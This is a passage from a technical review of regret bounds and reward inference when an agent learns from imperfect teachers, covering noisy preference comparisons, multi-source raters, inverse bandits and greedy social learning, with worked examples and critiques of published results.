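Behavioural noise affects the bound mainly through α₁. If β is small, g is 1 and f₂ is K, so the comparisons don't help. Limited exploration affects the bound through α₂, which is zero for a teacher who knows θ exactly. If N, β and λ all grow, f₁ falls to 1/T and the formula for f₂ gives a smaller value too. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the resulting regret as constant in one passage and as of order √(ln K + ln T) in a remark.

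However, the two parameters do not substitute for each other. If β grows while λ stays fixed, the term βα₂ eventually dominates the exponent in f₁, so f₁ approaches 1 and the bound becomes linear in T. A very deliberate teacher with the wrong weights repeats the same wrong rankings, so the proof cannot use her consistency to show that the best arm is in U. The agent's actual regret need not be linear, because it can use the rewards it sees to correct for her errors.

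The formula for f₂ cannot be right as published. A perfect teacher prefers the second-worst arm to the worst, so after enough random comparisons U contains every arm except the worst. Yet f₂ falls below 1 as β and T grow, even though U always contains at least one arm. The general conclusion still holds for a perfect teacher, because an agent with the correct posterior would discard every arm that had lost a comparison. But the theorem does not establish the size of the saving for a teacher with finite β.

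The paper also claims that the number of comparisons needed to rank two arms falls as 1/β, whereas the Hoeffding calculation gives 1/β². For β = 1, a gap of 0.1, an even prior and 99% confidence, the paper's formula gives 46 comparisons, but the majority of 47 comparisons is wrong about 37% of the time. The formula actually gives the lead in wins that one arm needs over the other. A noisy teacher builds that lead slowly because most of her answers cancel.

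Comparisons helped more in simulations than the theorem guarantees. By default, Agnihotri and colleagues used ten arms described by four numbers each, 20 comparisons, β = 10, λ = 100 and 100 rounds. At these values the theorem gives a regret bound of about 60, while the same formula without comparisons gives about 48. But in the simulations, they found that even five comparisons from a teacher with β = 5 reduced regret by 25% to 50%. Regret also fell as β or λ rose. These results are averages over only five runs on synthetic data.

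### Errors that shrink over time

Posterior sampling needs a probability model of the teacher's errors. Cheng and colleagues assume only that the errors are bounded. In round t, the teacher prefers a to a′ with probability

σ(μ(a) − μ(a′) + cₜ), where |cₜ| ≤ C·t^(ρ−1).

The error cₜ may depend on the two options and on everything that has happened so far. The link function accounts for behavioural noise, so cₜ represents the remaining systematic mistakes. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how slowly these mistakes shrink. If ρ is 1, they may never shrink, and if ρ is 0, they shrink like 1/t. The total error over T rounds is of order T^ρ for any ρ above 0.

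The empirical-model assumption suggests ρ = 1/2 if the teacher keeps trying the options and averages the results, because her sampling error then falls roughly as 1/√t. If she stops trying some options, her error about those stays constant, and ρ is 1.

Cheng and colleagues study options that are points in a d-dimensional space, with a value function that has a single smooth peak. They prove that no agent can guarantee regret below order

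d·max(√T, T^ρ),

even if it knows ρ. Over a million rounds, constants aside, max(√T, T^ρ) is 1,000 for ρ = 0.5, about 32,000 for ρ = 0.75 and a million for ρ = 1. A teacher who improves at the usual statistical rate therefore does not worsen the growth of regret, but one who improves more slowly does.

The origin of T^ρ is easiest to see in one dimension, with numerical feedback instead of comparisons. Let the value of action a be θa − a²/2, where θ is either b or −b and a lies between −b and b. The best action is a = θ. If the teacher's error cancels the term θa, the agent receives the same feedback in both cases and cannot learn the sign of θ. Its loss is (θ − a)²/2, which averages at least b²/2 over the two cases, whichever action it picks. The teacher's error is at most b², so setting b² = C·T^(ρ−1) keeps the error within the permitted size in every round. The agent's total loss over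 T rounds then averages at least C·T^ρ/2 over the two cases.

The RoSMID algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In each round, it asks the teacher to compare the current action with a random nearby one, uses the answer to estimate which direction improves the outcome, and takes a small step that way. The step size is proportional to T^(−max(1/2, ρ)), up to a logarithmic factor, so the steps are smaller when larger errors are expected.

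This requires knowing ρ, and guessing has a price. Suppose the agent sets its step size in proportion to T^(−α). On some problems its regret is then at least of order T^α, even if the teacher makes no systematic mistakes. If her total error is of order T^ρ, the upper bound is of order

dT^α + √d·T^(ρ + (1−α)/2) + dT^ρ.

For ρ = 0.75, this bound grows slowest when α = 5/6. Over a million rounds, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with about 32,000 for an agent that knows ρ. With the same setting, an agent with a perfect teacher can also have regret on the order of 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

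Earlier lower bounds of the same order assumed that corruption could be arbitrary and need not fade. Cheng and colleagues think this suggests that knowing the errors decay may not make learning easier, but the earlier results concern different sets of options. In simulations with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, RoSMID's regret grew no faster than T^ρ for ρ from 0.5 up to 1. When the algorithms were not given ρ, RoSMID did best, but Sparring, a heuristic with no guarantee, did about as well.

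### Several sources with a limited error budget

An agent can also put the same comparison to several sources. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider T episodes of a task. In each, the agent performs the task with its own policy and once more with a fixed reference policy. Then M sources, which may be people or automatic raters, each say which attempt was better. Let pₜ* be the probability that an ideal rater would prefer the agent's attempt in episode t, and let pₜᵐ be the same probability for source m. The imperfection budget ω limits each source's total deviation:

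Σₜ |pₜᵐ − pₜ*| ≤ ω.

Regret here is the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference policy, again summed over episodes. Low regret of this kind does not guarantee low regret in reward, because the policy that wins comparisons most often may not have the highest expected reward, as Xu and colleagues' example shows.

Shi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √(T/M) + ω, up to logarithms, and prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than max(√(T/M), ω). The two expressions never differ by more than a factor of two. Shi and colleagues call this the "best of both regimes", because one algorithm benefits from additional sources when imperfection is small and has regret of order at most ω when it is large. The bound is simplest when the agent already knows how its actions change the state. Otherwise it has further terms, because more sources do not give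 the agent more experience of the environment.

Suppose there are 10,000 episodes and ω is 20. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound is 120 with one source, 40 with 25 sources and 30 with 100, and it never falls below 20. Adding more sources helps little once √(T/M) has fallen to ω, which happens here at 25 sources.

The additive ω is unavoidable because all the sources can make the same mistake. If a better policy would win a fraction p more of the comparisons, the sources' errors can hide this for about ω/p episodes before each source uses up its budget of ω. The agent may lose p in each of those episodes, for a total of about ω.

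An agent that ignores imperfection can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an agent pools all the labels, treats them as unbiased and explores optimistically. Its regret is at least of order ω√T or T, whichever is smaller. In the example, ω√T is 2,000. The sources' bias skews the agent's estimate, and the true value may fall outside its margin of error, which allows only for random noise. Optimistic exploration then leads the agent to repeatedly choose the policy that the bias favours. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to episodes it is uncertain about, so the imperfection only adds a term to its regret.

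The budget is strict for people with fixed misconceptions. An ω of 20 over 10,000 episodes allows an average deviation of only 0.2 percentage points per comparison. A teacher who is off by five points every time accumulates a total deviation of 500. Her total grows linearly with T, and so does the regret bound. Her mistakes fit a sublinear budget only if they fade or affect comparisons that rarely come up. The budget also counts some harmless errors. If the ideal rater prefers A 73% of the time and a noisier one prefers it 62% of the time, both rank the options correctly, but the noisier rater uses 0.11 of her budget on every comparison.

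### Choosing which teacher to ask

An agent may be able to choose one source instead of asking them all. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, by Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), describes a bandit in which pulling an arm produces an item, and the agent sees the item but not its value. At each step the agent can pull an arm or pay a teacher to compare two random items. The teachers differ in β and price, but all know the true values, so the model includes behavioural noise but not limited exploration by the teachers.

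The agent keeps a probability distribution over the items' values and over how often each arm produces each item. It then simulates possible futures to decide whether another answer is worth asking for, and whom to ask. Freedman and colleagues give no finite-time regret bound. The agent's choices approach the best possible ones as the number of simulations per step grows, but the paper has no proof of how close they come with a limited number. The paper also gives an upper limit on the number of queries the agent needs, but this limit falls as the required confidence rises, so it cannot be right as stated.

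In the main experiment, an agent recommends conferences to a student who finds some types of paper more relevant than others. It can ask three professors, with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 such problems, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, active selection earned more discounted reward than agents that explored for a fixed time and then committed to one conference. It also did much better than a version that could decide when to ask but was assigned a random professor. That version usually failed to identify the best conference.

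The comparison with fixed exploration is not entirely fair, because the fixed-exploration agents learned only from the professor with β = 0.01. That professor picks the better of two papers just 52% of the time, even when their relevance differs by 8 points. A baseline that learned from the accurate professor would have better tested whether planning when to ask is worthwhile.

In a second experiment, the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine, and the teachers were three tests for COVID-19: a symptom survey for $1.20, an antigen test for $42 and a laboratory PCR test for $62. Active selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. But an agent that picked arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward, because it had no testing costs. Active selection did better overall only because Freedman and colleagues also counted identifying the best vaccine as a goal of the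 trial.

### Why a noisier teacher can be more informative

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that an agent should often ask a teacher with a lower β, even when the teacher with the highest β charges the same price. As with demonstrations, a teacher's answers reveal how large the gap between two options is only if she sometimes errs.

Suppose the agent already knows that A is better than B and only needs to find out whether the gap is 1 or 3. The size of the gap could matter if another choice offers a mixture of A and something worse. A perfect teacher prefers A every time in both cases, so her answers don't help the agent tell which gap is right. A teacher with β = 1 prefers A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. After 20 comparisons, the odds in favour of the true gap are typically at least 30 to 1.

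Too much noise also makes comparisons useless. The professor with β = 0.01 prefers the better paper 51.5% of the time when the gap is 6 and 52.0% when it is 8. Telling these apart with odds of 10 to 1 would take about 46,000 comparisons, but the experiment lasted only 1,000 steps. The advantage of choosing among the professors probably came from avoiding the two unreliable ones, not from learning from their mistakes.

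Barnett and colleagues tested the idea more directly with 21 simulated teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. The agent had to learn how much a user cared about a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Before each question, it calculated which teacher's answer would reduce its expected error most. Over 100 runs of 100 questions each, this worked better than always asking the teacher with the highest β, picking one at random or always using β = 1. The agent began with very deliberate teachers, who quickly settled which options were better. It moved to noisier ones as its beliefs narrowed.

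The best teacher therefore depends on what the agent already knows. For Gaussian beliefs about the gap, Barnett and colleagues found that a high β is more informative when the agent has no idea which option is better, or when it is very uncertain about the gap. A lower β is better when the agent is fairly sure which option is better but not by how much.

The advantage also shrinks if the agent can ask varied questions. A perfect teacher who compares many different restaurants reveals how she trades cleanliness against spiciness, because her preference switches at a particular exchange rate. She can reveal everything except the overall scale of her values. That scale doesn't affect which restaurant is best, but it matters when the agent has to weigh a better choice against something measured in different units, such as the burden of asking another question.

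Neither algorithm for choosing teachers allows for errors in the values a teacher perceives, so an inexperienced teacher who always gives the same wrong answer would count as highly reliable.

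## What can be learned by watching a person who is still learning?

The inexperienced doctor tried treatment A once and never went back to it, so an agent that saw only her prescriptions could not discover her mistake. Other doctors keep trying the alternatives and make fewer mistakes each month. Changes in such a teacher's choices over time are evidence about the rewards, even for an agent that never sees the rewards themselves.

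*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent can infer from watching a teacher who is still learning. In each round, the teacher takes an action and sees its reward, but the agent sees only the action. Before each round t, the agent forms an estimate Rₜ of the true reward function R* from the teacher's earlier actions.

The paper has two models of the teacher. A no-regret teacher has a total regret of at most f(T) after T rounds, where f grows more slowly than T. The model says nothing else about how she learns. A Boltzmann teacher makes Boltzmann choices with a fixed β, based on her current estimates R̂ₜ of the rewards. These estimates approach the truth, in the sense that

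Σₜ maxₐ |R̂ₜ(a) − R*(a)| ≤ f(T),

where f(T) is of order T^α for some α below 1. Because β is fixed, a Boltzmann teacher keeps making slips even when she knows every reward exactly, so she is not a no-regret learner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the agent's error in three ways. The best-response distance is the true reward lost by taking, in each round, the action that looks best under the agent's estimate:

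D_BR = Σₜ [maxₐ R*(a) − R*(bₜ)], where bₜ is the best action under Rₜ.

The first measure, best-response distance, is the regret of an agent that acts on its latest estimate. It can be zero even when the agent is wrong about every action except the best one. The second measure compares the Boltzmann choices that Rₜ implies with those that R* implies, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. The third is the largest error in any action's estimated reward, summed over rounds.

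### Copying the teacher's last action

An agent learning from a no-regret teacher can achieve a low best-response distance with a simple strategy. In each round, it assigns a reward of 1 to the teacher's last action and 0 to all others, so its best response is to copy that action.

To bound the cost, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write ℓₜ for the reward the teacher loses in round t by not taking the best action. In round 1 the agent has seen nothing and loses at most 1. In every later round t it loses ℓₜ₋₁, because it repeats her previous action. Therefore

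D_BR ≤ 1 + ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_(T−1) ≤ 1 + f(T).

The last step holds because ℓ_T cannot be negative, so the sum without it is at most the teacher's regret. If she gives the worse of two treatments to 107 patients and their cure rates differ by 0.2, her regret is 21.4 cures, and an agent that copies her loses at most 22.4.

This is a sublinear bound against the optimal policy for an agent that sees no rewards. It doesn't contradict the example of the two clinics, because the doctor who wrongly gave up on A loses 0.2 cures with every patient and so is not a no-regret learner. The theorem assumes that the teacher's ignorance fades, and the agent can't check this from her actions.

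The agent may also need to settle on one action after T rounds. If it picks a past round at random and adopts the action the teacher took then, its expected loss per future round is at most f(T)/T. If it adopts her most frequent action, the bound is K times larger, where K is the number of actions, because she may have taken that action in only 1/K of the rounds. With ten treatments, 10,000 patients and a regret of 100, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.1 per patient.

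For tasks with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that the agent copy the action the teacher last took in the same state. They state a regret bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states, and say that the same proof works. However, the bound is false if the task contains a trap. Suppose one action in the starting state leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to a dead end. A perfect teacher has zero regret, so the stated bound is 3, the number of states. But the agent must make its first choice before seeing the teacher's, and if it guesses wrong, its regret is about T.

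The argument does work for a different measure, the long-run value that the agent's choice would lose in each state the teacher visits. If a single choice can lose at most C, the agent's choices on the first visits to all the states lose at most C|S| in total. On each later visit, the agent's choice loses as much as the teacher's previous choice in that state. The total loss is then at most C|S| plus the teacher's own losses by the same measure, which gives the published form when C = 1.

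Copying by state is useless if no state recurs, for example because each patient has a different combination of age, weight and test results. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, study this case for rewards that are a weighted sum of such features. Their agent discards the early rounds, in which the teacher was mostly exploring, and then chooses the weights whose recommended actions most often match her later actions.

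Suppose that in the later rounds the teacher has at most probability η of departing from the best action for any given patient. When the agent's rule recommends a wrong action, it agrees with her with probability at most η, while the best rule agrees with her with probability at least 1 − η. Each wrong recommendation therefore adds at least 1 − 2η to the expected number of disagreements, compared with the best rule. If η is 10% and the agent's rule disagrees with her 4 percentage points more often than the best rule would, the agent's rule is wrong for at most 4%/0.8 = 5% of patients.

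After N observed rounds, the expected loss per future patient falls as 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the average loss of a teacher who sees rewards and has regret of order √N. Kong and colleagues' condition on η is stricter than no regret, although they argue that any no-regret teacher meets it. For example, a teacher who experiments on patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has regret of at most √N, but she may choose wrongly in all of those rounds.

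### What a teacher who never experiments hides

A learner who copies the teacher finds the best action but may learn nothing about the rewards of the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a teacher who takes the same action in every round. She has zero regret whether that action earns 1 and the rest earn nothing or all actions earn the same, so the learner can't tell the two cases apart by watching her.

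Suppose there are two actions and the reward function is either (1, 0) or (½, ½). The agent sees the same data in both cases, so its estimates must be the same too. The two functions differ by ½ for each action, so by the triangle inequality the agent's errors in the two cases add up to at least ½ in every round. Over T rounds, its total error is therefore at least T/4 in one of the cases. The Boltzmann choice probabilities implied by the two functions also differ, so the KL measure grows linearly as well.

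This matters when the best action becomes unavailable. If the hospital runs out of treatment A, an agent that knows only that A is best has no basis for choosing between B and C.

The counterexample depends on a weak definition of a no-regret learner. Its teacher chose the right action by luck and never tried another. A method with low regret in every environment can't do this, because it has to try actions before it can rule them out. But even a teacher who always explores enough may reveal only which action she prefers. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, give the example of explore-then-commit, in which the teacher picks arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, then always takes the one with the highest average reward. Her regret is of order T^(2/3) on every bandit. But she explores for the same length of time whether the arms differ slightly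 or enormously, so her actions don't show how large the differences are.

### Recovering rewards from a noisy teacher

A Boltzmann teacher never stops taking the worse actions altogether, and how often she takes them depends on their rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agent works backwards from these frequencies. Let pₜ(a) be the share of the first t − 1 rounds in which the teacher took action a. The agent chooses the reward function whose Boltzmann probabilities equal these shares:

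Rₜ(a) = (1/β)·(log pₜ(a) − the average of log pₜ over all actions) + constant.

The agent has to know β and the sum of all the rewards. It needs the sum because the teacher's choice frequencies determine only the differences between rewards. If β = 10 and the teacher prescribes A to 73% of patients and B to 27%, the estimated difference between their rewards is log(0.73/0.27)/10, or about 0.1.

The accuracy of this estimate is the subject of the paper's Proposition 5. Let p*(a) be the probability of action a for a Boltzmann teacher who knows R* exactly. The formula above also holds with R* and p* in place of Rₜ and pₜ. Subtracting one version from the other gives

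maxₐ |Rₜ(a) − R*(a)| ≤ (2/β) · maxₐ |log pₜ(a) − log p*(a)|.

The factor of 2 appears because both an action's own logarithm and the average over all actions may be wrong. The logarithms of two probabilities differ by at most the difference between the probabilities divided by the smaller one. If κₜ is the smallest probability that pₜ or p* assigns to any action, then

maxₐ |Rₜ(a) − R*(a)| ≤ (2/(βκₜ)) · maxₐ |pₜ(a) − p*(a)|.

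The teacher's own probabilities changed as she learned. Let p̄ₜ(a) be the average of the probabilities with which she chose a in the rounds so far. The remaining difference splits into two parts:

pₜ(a) − p*(a) = [pₜ(a) − p̄ₜ(a)] + [p̄ₜ(a) − p*(a)].

The first bracket, the observer–learner error, is sampling noise. It is the difference between how often the teacher took an action and how often she would be expected to, given her probabilities. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to draws that depend on earlier results, bounds this error by √(2 log(2K(T−1)/ε)/(t−1)). With probability at least 1 − ε, the bound holds for all K actions and all rounds up to T.

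The other bracket, the learner–truth error, comes from the teacher's incomplete learning. If her estimates of the rewards are all within e of the truth, her Boltzmann probabilities are within βe/2 of p*. Averaged over the past rounds, the difference is at most (β/2)·f(t−1)/(t−1). Inserting both limits gives

maxₐ |Rₜ(a) − R*(a)| ≤ (2/(βκₜ))·√(2 log(2K(T−1)/ε)/(t−1)) + (1/κₜ)·f(t−1)/(t−1).

Proposition 5 sums this bound over rounds, starting once the teacher has taken every action at least once. If f(t) = √t and κ stays above some fixed value, the total error grows as √T, up to logarithms. A similar result holds for tasks with several states, with the error in each state weighted by how often the teacher has visited it. This bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

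For two treatments with a gap of 0.1 and β = 10, κ is about 0.27. After 10,000 patients, with f(t) = √t and 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.039 and the learning term about 0.037. The bound is loose, since the typical sampling error in each estimated reward would be only about 0.001.

Watching the teacher for longer reduces the sampling term whatever she knows, but it reduces the learning term only if she keeps learning. If her estimate of some reward stays wrong by b, then f(t) is at least bt, and the learning term never falls below b/κ. Lowering β raises the sampling term, but the learning term has no factor of β in front of it, because a noisier teacher's choices respond less to her mistakes but also less to the true rewards.

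### Why rare actions are hard to value

The factor 1/κ arises because the logarithm is steep near zero. With β = 10, changing an action's share from 50% to 51% changes the estimated gap by 0.004, while changing it from 2% to 1% changes the gap by 0.07. The agent therefore needs much more precise frequency estimates for actions the teacher rarely takes.

Old mistakes also affect these estimates for a long time. Suppose the true gap is 1 and β is 10, so a fully informed teacher would give B to about one patient in 22,000. While treating her first 100 patients, this teacher believed the treatments were equally good and gave B to 50 of them. After 10,000 patients, B's share is 0.5%, about a hundred times its probability under the true rewards, and the agent estimates a gap of 0.53 instead of 1. Discarding the first 100 patients would remove the old mistakes, but it would probably leave no prescriptions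 of B, and the agent couldn't compute an estimate because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Proposition 5 also excludes the rounds before the teacher has tried every action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this period can be long when there are many actions. The bound is still useless just after the period ends. An action that has appeared only once has a share of 1/(t−1), so 1/κ is at least t − 1 and the sampling term is larger than any possible reward.

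Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture better guarantees for the Boltzmann teacher. They expect some algorithm to keep the total KL error to order β√(KT) or, when there are several states, to order β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. They list the KL and best-response bounds for this teacher as open problems.

Weaker versions already follow from Proposition 5. If every estimated reward is within e of its true value, the action with the highest estimated reward loses at most 2e, and the KL divergence is at most 2βe. An open question is whether an algorithm can avoid the factor 1/κ and the long wait for rare actions.

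The paper also claims that a bound on the KL error gives a best-response bound of the same order. This is true when rewards are fixed and one action is clearly best, with a constant that depends on the gap between that action and the next best. But when gaps can be arbitrarily small, the proof gives only √(T × the KL bound), so the conjectured KL bound of √T would give a best-response bound of T^(3/4).

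### What the end of exploration reveals

A teacher who tries every option and then drops the bad ones also reveals how bad they are, because she drops a terrible option sooner than a slightly inferior one. Guo and colleagues call the task of estimating each option's reward from a low-regret teacher's actions the inverse bandit problem. They trace the idea to Stuart Russell, who asked in 1998 whether an observer could infer an agent's reward function while the agent was still learning.

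They first prove a limit that applies to every observer and every teacher. Let n be the expected number of times the teacher tries an inferior arm. For any bandit whose rewards are 0 or 1 and whose means lie between 1/4 and 3/4, there is another bandit such that the agent's expected error about that arm, in at least one of the two, is at least

(1/16) · min(1/√n, 1).

The reason is that even an agent that saw all the rewards would have only about n samples from that arm.

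Guo and colleagues then show how to come close to this limit when the agent knows the teacher's method. One such method is successive elimination, in which the teacher tries all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average falls too far below the highest. With the usual margins, after n trials of each arm, she drops an arm if it trails by 2√(2 ln T/n). So when she drops an arm, the agent knows that its average trailed by about this amount. If T is 10,000 and she drops treatment B after 460 trials of each treatment, the agent estimates a gap of 0.4. If she drops it after 1,840, the estimate is 0.2.

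The other method is optimistic exploration, in which the teacher picks the arm with the highest average plus bonus. When she switches from B back to A, the two sums are nearly equal, so the gap between the averages roughly equals the difference between the bonuses, which depends only on how often she has tried each arm. In the earlier UCB1 example with T = 10,000, she had tried A 400 times and returned to it after 107 trials of B. The bonuses are then 0.215 and 0.415, so the agent estimates a gap of 0.20. The agent has seen no outcomes, but its estimate matches the gap between her averages of 70% and 50%.

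For both methods, once T is large enough, the expected error is at most a constant times

√(log(n√K)/n).

This is within a logarithmic factor of the lower limit and close to the accuracy the agent would get by averaging the rewards themselves.

If the agent knows the teacher's method but not the width of the margins, it can still estimate the gaps up to a common factor. For example, it might learn that B is twice as far below the best treatment as C. But if it knows only that the teacher's number of trials is of order (log T)/gap², its estimates may never converge, because the unknown constant may differ between arms.

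### The cost of learning more from the teacher

With two arms, the teacher's regret is the gap Δ times n, the number of times she tries the worse arm. An error of order 1/√n is therefore of order √(Δ/regret), so the teacher must lose four times as much reward to halve the agent's error. A teacher who learns efficiently tries the worse arm only about (log T)/Δ² times in T rounds. Increasing T from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles log T and reduces the agent's error by only about 30%.

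Guo and colleagues make this trade-off adjustable by replacing the log T term in the teacher's margins with (T^α − 1)/α. The teacher explores more as α increases, and the regret is of order T^α. At T = 10,000, setting α to 0.25 raises the term from 9.2 to 36, so the teacher explores about four times as much and the agent's error falls by about half.

In simulations with an optimistic teacher (α = 0.15 or 0.25) and two arms whose mean rewards were 1 and ½, the agent's mean squared error fell in nearly inverse proportion as the teacher's regret grew. The results for both values of α lay on the same curve. With four arms whose mean rewards were 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, the agent estimated the worst arm least accurately because the teacher tried it least.

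A second set of experiments used charging protocols for batteries. These experiments usually seek the protocol that makes a battery last longest, and the inverse problem is to recover the lifetimes of the others from the order of the trials. Guo and colleagues fitted lifetime distributions to a mix of real measurements and physical simulations, then ran an optimistic algorithm on them 250 times. With 20 protocols at high temperature, where expected lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208, the estimates improved as the experiment went on. In a comparison with four protocols, the agent estimated one protocol's lifetime more accurately at low temperature, where lifetimes ranged only from 901 to 962. The algorithm took longer to rule out that protocol because the gap was smaller.

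All these teachers were algorithms whose rules the agent knew. Guo and colleagues leave randomized methods, which may describe people better, to future work. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to linear bandits with a teacher who eliminates arms in phases. For longer tasks, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an agent that sees the teacher's successive policies and looks for a reward function that explains each change.

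### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study a teacher who randomizes. They try to recover what she currently believes instead of the true rewards. Their reference teacher approximates Thompson sampling. She has a Gaussian belief about each arm, with mean mₐ and standard deviation σₐ, and picks arm a with probability

qₐ = v((mₐ − c)/σₐ).

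Here v is a fixed function that rises from 0 to 1, and c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that knows v and qₐ can invert v to find zₐ = (mₐ − c)/σₐ. It can also work out σₐ, which depends on how often the teacher tried each arm but not on the outcomes. Since c is the same for every arm, it cancels when the agent computes the difference between two beliefs:

m_A − m_B = z_A·σ_A − z_B·σ_B.

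For example, let v be the standard normal distribution function, and suppose the teacher picks A 90% of the time with σ_A = 0.05 and σ_B = 0.1. Then z_A is 1.28 and z_B is −1.28, so she believes the gap is 0.19. If her belief is wrong because she has explored too little, the agent recovers that wrong belief.

A single choice doesn't reveal a probability, so the agent needs many choices made under the same beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues therefore let the teacher update her beliefs only after each batch of rounds. With four arms and 20 batches of 1,000 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that every observed frequency is within 6.4 percentage points of the true probability. This margin is too wide for rare choices. In the example above, a teacher who picks B 1% of the time believes the gap is 0.35, while one who picks it 0.1% of the time believes it is 0.46.

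Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the teacher picks an arm other than her most frequent one, and in which both arms have at least a minimum probability. Such rounds become rare as she settles on one arm. In a simulation of 2,000 rounds with a minimum probability of 40%, the average error in the usable rounds levelled off. The paper's main error measure kept falling, but much of that decline doesn't reflect better estimates, because the measure divides the total error by the number of all rounds, including those in which the agent estimates nothing.

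### Why a perfect teacher would reveal less

As with comparisons, a teacher who never makes mistakes shows which option is best but not by how much. With two treatments, her prescriptions contain at most one bit of information, no matter how many the agent observes.

An agent can learn more from a noisier teacher, up to a point. Consider a Boltzmann teacher with known β who chooses between two actions, and an agent that estimates the gap in value between them. The estimate is most precise, relative to the size of the gap, when the teacher picks the worse action about 8% of the time. After a thousand rounds, the typical error is then about 5% of the gap, compared with about 63% if she picks the worse action 47.5% of the time. If she picks it only once in 22,000 rounds, the agent will probably never see her do so in a thousand rounds and can conclude only that the gap is large.

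Systematic errors can be informative too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver behind a slower car. A driver who plans far ahead stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrational teacher, including noisy, short-sighted and overoptimistic ones, in 20 random decision processes with ten states and two actions. The agent knew exactly how each teacher erred and had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. With 30 observed steps, the agent inferred the reward function better from seven of the eight kinds than from a perfectly rational teacher, when the researchers set the irrationality to its most informative level.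 The exception was a teacher with a distorted sense of gains and losses. Too much irrationality often made inference worse.

To use this information, the agent needs to know why the teacher made suboptimal choices. If the doctor who gave A to 400 patients and B to 107 was exploring optimistically, the agent should infer a gap of 0.20. If she knew the rewards and was making Boltzmann choices with β = 10, it should infer a gap of 0.13.

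## Can the agent make up for what the person has not explored?

The doctor who gave up on treatment A would probably correct her mistake if she tried it a few more times. An agent that only watches her can't make that happen, but one that chooses treatments itself, or pays her to choose them, might. The value of this help depends on how badly people do when they never explore.

### People who always choose what looks best

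*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies people who choose one after another between two arms, like customers who read every earlier review of two products, buy the one that looks better and review it. Each person sees all earlier choices and their rewards, which are 0 or 1, plus the results of N₀ initial trials of each arm. The mathematics is the same for one person with a perfect memory making all the choices. She is greedy if she always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far.

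If arm A has a mean of 0.6, arm B has a mean of 0.5, and each gets nine initial trials, then A succeeds in at most three of its trials with probability 9.9%. If B's average then stays above 1/3 forever, nobody tries A again, so A's average never changes. A count that rises by 2 with each success of B and falls by 1 with each failure is positive exactly when B's average is above 1/3. From a positive count of x, the probability that it ever falls to zero is about 0.618ˣ. Averaging over the possible results of B's first nine trials gives a 67% probability that B's average stays above 1/3 from then on.

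The two arms' rewards are independent, so both events happen with probability 6.7%. When they do, everyone loses 0.1 per round, so the expected regret over a million rounds is at least 6,700. The more obvious failure, in which A fails all nine trials, has only a 0.03% chance of happening.

The proof by Banihashem and colleagues has the same two parts, but it covers a wider range of attitudes. Each person may value an arm at anything within √(η/n) of its average, where n is the number of trials of that arm so far. If both means are some distance from 0 and 1, and N₀ is large enough relative to η, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better arm is at least of order

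√((1 + η)/N₀) · exp(−C(η + N₀Δ²)),

where Δ is the gap between the means and C is a constant. The regret over T rounds is at least this probability times ΔT. For greedy people, η is zero. If the gap is also small compared with 1/√N₀, the bound on the failure probability is of order 1/√N₀, so four times as many initial trials only halve it. The requirement on N₀ is strict for other attitudes. With means between 0.3 and 0.7 and η = 1, it is over 700 trials of each arm. A companion theorem covers smaller numbers but allows some early choices of the better arm.

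Optimists value each arm at the top of its range, so an arm with few trials looks more attractive to them. In the example, B's average eventually settles at 0.5. Greedy people can therefore abandon A for good if it succeeds in at most four of its nine trials, which has a probability of 27%. With η = 1, A's bonus after nine trials is 1/3, so they can abandon it at that point only if it succeeds at most once. That probability is 0.4%, although they may still abandon A after a few more trials. In general, the regret of optimists is at most of order

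T·Δ(1 + log(1/Δ))·exp(−cη) + η/Δ,

where c is another constant. More optimism shrinks the first term exponentially and raises the second, the cost of exploring, only linearly. But for any fixed η the first term still grows linearly with T. The UCB1 algorithm avoids this because its bonus corresponds to η = 2 ln T, which is about 18 for ten thousand rounds.

A few optimists are enough, because the others see their results and follow them. If each person is an optimist with probability q and everyone else stays within the permitted range, the second term becomes η/(qΔ) and the first does not change. With one optimist in a hundred, exploration can therefore take a hundred times as long. The lower bound on failure for greedy people also applies to pessimists, who value each arm at the bottom of its range, however pessimistic they are.

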